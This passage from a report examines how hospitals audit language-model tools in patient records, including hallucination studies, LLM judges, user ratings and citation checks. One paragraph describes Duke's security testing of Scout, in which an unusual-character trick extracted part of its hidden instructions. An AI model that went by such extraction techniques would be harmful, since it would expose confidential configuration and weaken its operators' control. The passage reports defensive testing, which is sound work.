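There is better evidence that checking itself finds faults. *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic. The vendor reported an AUC of roughly 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the model on their own patients, they got 0.63. Hundreds of health systems had installed it before those results came out. Many of them may have had a policy and a committee, but the problem came to light when researchers compared the model's predictions with what happened to patients.

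A hospital can apply the same distinction when it chooses checklist items. The answer to "Is there a process for monitoring data quality?" will be yes every year. To answer "How many of last week's 25 dose recommendations used the latest creatinine?", someone has to open the traces, and the number may be too low.

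## What audits of hospital systems have found

Several hospitals have published evaluations of language models that their own staff use. Most compare the claims in an answer with the patient's chart or collect clinicians' opinions. Few examine every step in the trace, but the evaluations have still found unsupported claims, a search that could fail unnoticed and a dose error that most readers would have missed.

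### Epic's summary tool in seven hospitals

Epic IP Insights is a tool in the Epic record that summarises a hospital inpatient's notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it in a seven-hospital health system and posted their study as a preprint on medRxiv. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool generated 706 summaries across 445 encounters in the study and used, on average, 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

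The researchers built an AI agent to detect hallucinations by splitting each summary into single factual claims and labeling each one. They developed it on 30 summaries and validated it on another five, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinated, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

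The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had generated the second version from scratch. In 32.7% of pairs the two versions matched word for word, and in 37.9% they had the same meaning. The second figure presumably includes the first, so only about 20 of the 259 pairs with different wording kept the same meaning. The researchers may have counted two summaries as different if one fact was added or missing. Yesil Science doesn't say whether the chart stayed the same between the two versions. If new notes arrived in between, the summary should have changed, and the comparison would be a poor measure of repeatability.

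In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The second figure seems more worrying as a sign of trust, because the summaries had seven flagged claims each, though Yesil Science presents it as a sign of mistrust.

### What "used" and "hallucinated" could mean

The figure does not fully support Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool ignored more than 94% of the record and was "cherry-picking" the patient's history. A note might count as used if the software put it in the prompt, or only if the summary drew on it. The total number of notes also matters. If a patient has 1,000 notes from the past ten years, a tool that read 58 of them might have covered the whole current stay, or might have missed the one letter about a serious bleed.

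The 5.8% therefore doesn't measure retrieval coverage, which would require clinicians to list the notes needed for a good summary of each patient. The low figure is still a useful warning. If a summary mentions no bleeding, a doctor considering rivaroxaban can't assume that the tool searched the whole chart for it.

The meaning of "hallucinated" is just as uncertain. Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated, but a detector might also flag a real event with the wrong date, a claim that contradicts a newer note, or a true claim whose source it failed to find. These errors have different causes and risks.

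The validation set is too small to show how many of the detector's flags were correct. The detector and the physicians agreed on 96.95% of 295 claims, so they disagreed on nine. If the detector flagged the same share of claims in those five summaries as in the rest, it flagged about 35. By the physicians' judgment, the error rate would then be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, or about 15% if all nine were errors that the detector missed. Five summaries also provide little evidence of how well a detector works across seven hospitals, since errors in the same summary tend to occur together. The study gives good reason to check these summaries, but "roughly one claim in ten" would describe its result better than a figure with two decimal places.

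### Similar checks at Duke and Stanford

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, Duke's record search tool, with 20 clinicians from seven specialties. Each clinician completed tasks on ten patient charts, five with Scout and five with the record alone, in a random order. The average time per case was 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 minutes without it. Senior physicians scored the submitted work out of ten for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing which method had produced it. Accuracy and relevance were about the same with both methods, and completeness was about 0.8 points higher with Scout. The researchers had asked clinicians to verify their work before submitting it, so these scores may not reflect the quality of Scout's unedited answers.

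In a separate check, GPT-4.1 compared Scout's outputs for all 70 tasks with the charts. It found 27 hallucinations (claims with no support in the chart) and 24 inaccuracies (claims the chart contradicted). Two-thirds of the outputs had neither.

Human reviewers then checked all 187 claims in the outputs for five patients. They agreed with the LLM judge on the 170 claims it had passed but overruled it on 11 of the 17 it had failed, in several cases because the judge had missed a correct citation by Scout. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 94% of claims even though most of its flags were wrong, which is a reason for caution about the similar agreement rate in the Epic study. However, the five patients weren't typical, because their outputs contained a third of all the flags in the 70 tasks.

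Six claims remained unsupported. The main faults were relying on information that newer notes contradicted and miscategorizing symptoms. Two of the six were true but lacked a proper citation. The reviewers found no claims that Scout had made up entirely, with no related text in the chart.

Yeh and colleagues later summarised this review as finding "no fabricated content", which is accurate but leaves out the six unsupported claims. A clearance calculated from last year's creatinine would not count as fabricated either, but it could lead to the wrong rivaroxaban dose.

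In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) applied a similar check to real ChatEHR conversations at Stanford. Their 10% sample from the first 12 weeks after the tool's wide release in September 2025 included 719 summaries. Their software divided each summary and the patient's record into short overlapping pieces. For each piece of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 similar pieces of the record, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether these supported the summary piece.

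The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, and half had no more than one unsupported claim. In the earlier pilot, a manual review found that most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who did what, or the care plan. Some of the flagged claims may be true, because the check begins with a search that can miss the supporting passage.

### Why nobody can rank these systems

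| | Epic IP Insights | Scout | ChatEHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 671 summaries | 70 outputs from trial tasks | 719 summaries from routine use |
| Automatic grader | Purpose-built AI agent | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Flagged claims per output | About 7.1 | About 0.7 | About 2.3 |
| What a flag covers | "Hallucinated" claims | Claims without support and contradictions | Claims without support and contradictions |
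| Human check of the grader | 295 claims from five summaries | 187 claims from five patients | Review of error types, with no agreement rate in the main text |

Epic's 11.79% and Scout's zero don't show that Scout is far safer, because the first figure counts everything that a detector flagged and the second counts only claims that people judged to have no basis in the chart. The closest equivalent for Scout is the 9.1% of the 187 claims that its judge flagged. After human review, 3.2% remained unsupported.

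The two systems also did different tasks. An Epic summary contained about 60 claims and covered whatever had happened to the patient. Scout's outputs in the human review averaged 37 claims and answered structured tasks on charts that physicians had picked because they knew them. The review found no fabrications in Scout's outputs, but 187 claims from five patients are too few to rule out an occasional one.

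To compare the two tools fairly, a hospital would have to run them on the same patients, with the same instructions and the same definition of an error. Physicians would then check samples of flagged and unflagged claims without knowing which tool wrote them.

At Stanford, inaccuracies outnumbered hallucinations by more than two to one. If the Epic detector counted only unsupported claims, a check that also counted contradictions might have found many more errors.

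### What Duke's logs can and can't prove

Yeh and colleagues analysed 11 months of Scout's logs, which covered 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users on 37,002 patient records. These counts measure how much Scout was used. A model sorted the tasks by type from the prompts, without reading the charts or Scout's responses, so the analysis adds no evidence about accuracy to that from the 187 claims.

Users asked Scout to summarise in 40.4% of tasks and to find particular facts in 15.9%. In another 14.7%, they asked it to calculate, score or judge something, such as whether a patient was eligible for a treatment. An auditor looking for errors might sample more of this last group, because a response can cite every fact correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

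The researchers removed 1,706 of 82,171 records from the logs, mostly because they were duplicates or seemed to have data in the wrong columns. A separate export of user sessions contained 101 fewer users than the task log. These gaps hardly affect a graph of adoption, but they would matter to someone trying to find every patient whose summary contained a particular error.

From January to April 2026, Duke's information security office reviewed Scout before its release to the whole health system. The testers tried to make Scout reveal one patient's data while working in another's chart, but failed. They found that a trick with unusual characters could extract more of Scout's hidden instructions than its developers intended. They also required independently verifiable audit logs, so the institute that built Scout sent the prompts and responses to Duke's central log index for protected health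 information.

This requirement makes sense because the same institute builds, runs and evaluates Scout. If the institute held the only logs, an outside reviewer investigating a wrong answer would have to trust the developers' copy. But Yeh and colleagues mention only prompts and responses in the central index. Unless the index also receives the intermediate searches, a reviewer could use it to confirm what Scout answered but not which notes it retrieved.

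Duke also uses the logs to control prompts that staff save and share, which it calls SmartTasks. Before sharing a SmartTask with a handful of users, a local team must test it on at least five patients and find more than 85% success in accuracy, completeness and relevance. To share it with up to about 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Once a SmartTask is approved for everyone, it undergoes continuing automatic fact-checks, consistency checks and audits by an LLM judge. Staff had used 752 SmartTasks by the end of the study, and two had completed this last stage.

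A faulty SmartTask can easily pass the first test by luck. If it fails for one patient in five, it has about a one-in-three chance of getting through five patients without a failure. Duke accepts more risk at this stage because few people are affected, and it requires clinicians to review the output every time they use a personal SmartTask.

### What ratings miss

Most of these systems let clinicians rate answers, which could help find errors, but users at the university hospital in Brussels rated few replies. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 eligible replies, or 5.8%. The share fell after the hospital opened the assistant to all physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations and left 190 ratings, fewer than one for every 100 replies.

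Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew that researchers were watching. They doubt that ratings alone are enough for continuous supervision, and suggest reviewing a sample of conversations and using a second model to detect unsafe replies. To protect patients' anonymity, they analyzed how staff used the assistant from each conversation's title and opening message, not from the replies.

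The pilot's comments also show which errors clinicians tend to notice. Of the 16 negative ratings with a stated reason, six were for an omission and only one was for a hallucination. The hallucination was a statement that the team was considering palliative care, which was true but not in the notes. These counts don't establish that hallucinations were rare, because doctors can easily spot the omission of a fact they already know but may not notice a plausible invention.

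One complaint about an omission arose because the hospital's data interface had not indexed some pathology results correctly. Testing retrieval on a few patients with known pathology reports could have found this fault before any doctor encountered it. Another physician gave a reply a thumbs-up but commented that it had misdescribed an eye operation by attributing both parts of the surgery to the same muscle. An audit that counted only thumbs ratings would have recorded this reply as a success.

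Low response rates are common in other systems too. In Scout's pilot, users rated 4.2% of interactions, and 62.5% of those ratings were favourable. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, two-thirds of it positive. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a more deliberate effort, in which physicians gave feedback on 208 summaries and rated 75 of them negatively. Two reviewers sorted the written comments into categories, including missing information, errors, and omissions caused by limits on how much text the tool could process. That last category would help a developer more than a thumbs-down because it identifies a cause.

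In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) tried to make more use of sparse user ratings by predicting which answers users would reject. They studied a record-based assistant at an academic medical centre. Several of them had also worked on ChatEHR. Users had rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, and 878 ratings remained after the researchers removed follow-up questions and incomplete entries.

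Researchers trained a simple statistical model to estimate, before the assistant answered, the chance that a user would give the answer a thumbs-down. The model used the wording of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would reply. Over 19 later weeks it achieved an AUC of 0.719, meaning it gave a rejected answer a higher risk than an accepted one about 72% of the time. With the wording alone, the figure was about 62%. Adding context improved the predictions, probably because a nurse and a radiologist want different things from an answer to the same question.

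The researchers suggest that the assistant could decline to answer questions flagged at a strict threshold, where 88% of the predicted rejections were correct. They also suggest using a loose threshold, which caught 99% of rejections, to trigger extra checks. The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging every question would catch 100%.

These predictions are a poor measure of error. Unell and colleagues note that users may reject a correct answer because of its style. It is more dangerous when users accept a wrong answer, as a doctor might if a well-written reply recommended 20 mg of rivaroxaban for a patient who needs 15 mg. The predictions are also made before the assistant answers, so they can't show that it used an old creatinine value. They might help a hospital choose some cases for review, as long as it also checks a random sample.

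### From the advice to the patient's notes

The largest review by physicians concerned a much simpler system. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there could press a button to send visit notes to GPT-4o, which replied with advice on diagnosis and treatment. The system didn't search guidelines or call tools, so there were no retrieved sources or intermediate steps to audit.

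Staff used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers drew a random sample by age group and recruited 30 Kenyan physicians to evaluate it. For each of 1,469 visits, the physicians compared the clinician's first notes, the tool's advice and the final notes. They judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines. Fifty responses (3.4%) contained a hallucination. In one, the model interpreted "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision.

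Harmful advice was more common than hallucination, appearing in 115 responses (7.8%). The most frequent problem was recommending an inappropriate drug, followed by omitting a critical possible diagnosis. Comparing each claim with the chart would miss many of these cases, because advice can be dangerous even when it contains no invented facts about the patient.

In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes. The tool also reduced a risk in the clinician's original plan in 118 visits. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but 22% of the beneficial advice, and conclude that harmful advice was much more likely to influence them.

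The comparison is weaker than it appears. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that in many of them the model had endorsed or failed to correct a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Such a mistake would appear in the final notes even if the clinician had ignored the model's advice, so some of the model's apparent influence may be the clinician's original plan carried forward. The ratings also depended on who gave them, since one evaluator raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

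Follow-up reviews found no adverse patient outcomes from the harmful advice, which is reassuring, but 67 cases are too few to exclude occasional harm. The Kenyan study can't show why the model gave bad advice. In a system with retrieval, a trace might have helped explain it. The study did check the patient's notes for the advice, a step missing from the claim checks at Duke and Stanford. Hospitals that audit a record assistant would do well to include this step.

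### Do clinicians open the citations?

A citation protects the patient only if somebody checks it. The usage figures for the Brussels assistant, Scout and ChatEHR cover users, conversations and ratings, but not the share of sources that clinicians opened. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring how often users view source documents, because people may check less as they get used to the tool. They do not report how often this happens, and ChatEHR's automatic citations were only planned at the time of their study.

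In a separate Stanford pilot, 11 hospital physicians received AI-written discharge summaries for their patients by email every morning for ten weeks. They were free to ignore the summaries but, to the researchers' surprise, used the tool (Stanford, 2026). According to the medical reference service epocrates, the software linked each statement to its source note. The physicians' use of the tool doesn't show how often they checked the summaries against those notes, because they could have used the summaries without following any links.

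Asking physicians how often they check would be a poor substitute for counting. In the same pilot, two-thirds said the tool saved them time, but the measured savings were small and not statistically significant. Their estimates of how often they check might be just as unreliable. The Scout trial can't show how often physicians check unprompted either, because its participants had instructions to verify their work.

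Hospitals could collect this evidence fairly easily. Scout opens an "evidence card" when a user selects a citation, and the software could log the time and the claim for each opening. A low rate of openings would need careful interpretation, since a doctor who ordered this morning's creatinine test may already know the result. The rate for claims the doctor is unlikely to know, such as a bleed treated at another hospital, would be more informative. A hospital could also put a few wrong citations into the charts of invented patients during training and count how many clinicians notice.

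### Repairs and patient outcomes

In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task at Duke noticed that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers familiar with how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. The team rewrote the task so that Scout copied medication details word for word and never calculated a dose. They later extended this rule to every user. They caught the error before the task went into clinical use, and no affected text entered a patient's chart.

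The following month, testing revealed that one of Scout's search agents could begin to return evidence and then fail, leaving the main model to write its answer without any. Scout checked for evidence only once, after the search agent had finished its turn. Duke moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before each new release.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examined AI-written summaries of patients' stays at NYU Langone. Some invented details remained even after doctors had edited the drafts. The hospital then linked every fact in a summary to the original note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. William Small, the study's lead author, warned that AI can convince clinicians that its output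 is correct. The links make checking faster, but clinicians still have to doubt the text enough to open them.

None of these evaluations measured whether an audit, or the repair that followed it, improved patients' health. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that Scout's effects on safety and quality remain unestablished and that they had no complete record of incidents. The Kenyan researchers looked for harm from the tool's advice but did not test whether auditing the tool prevents harm. A health system could test this by introducing trace audits in some hospitals before others and comparing how many wrong doses reach patients in each group.
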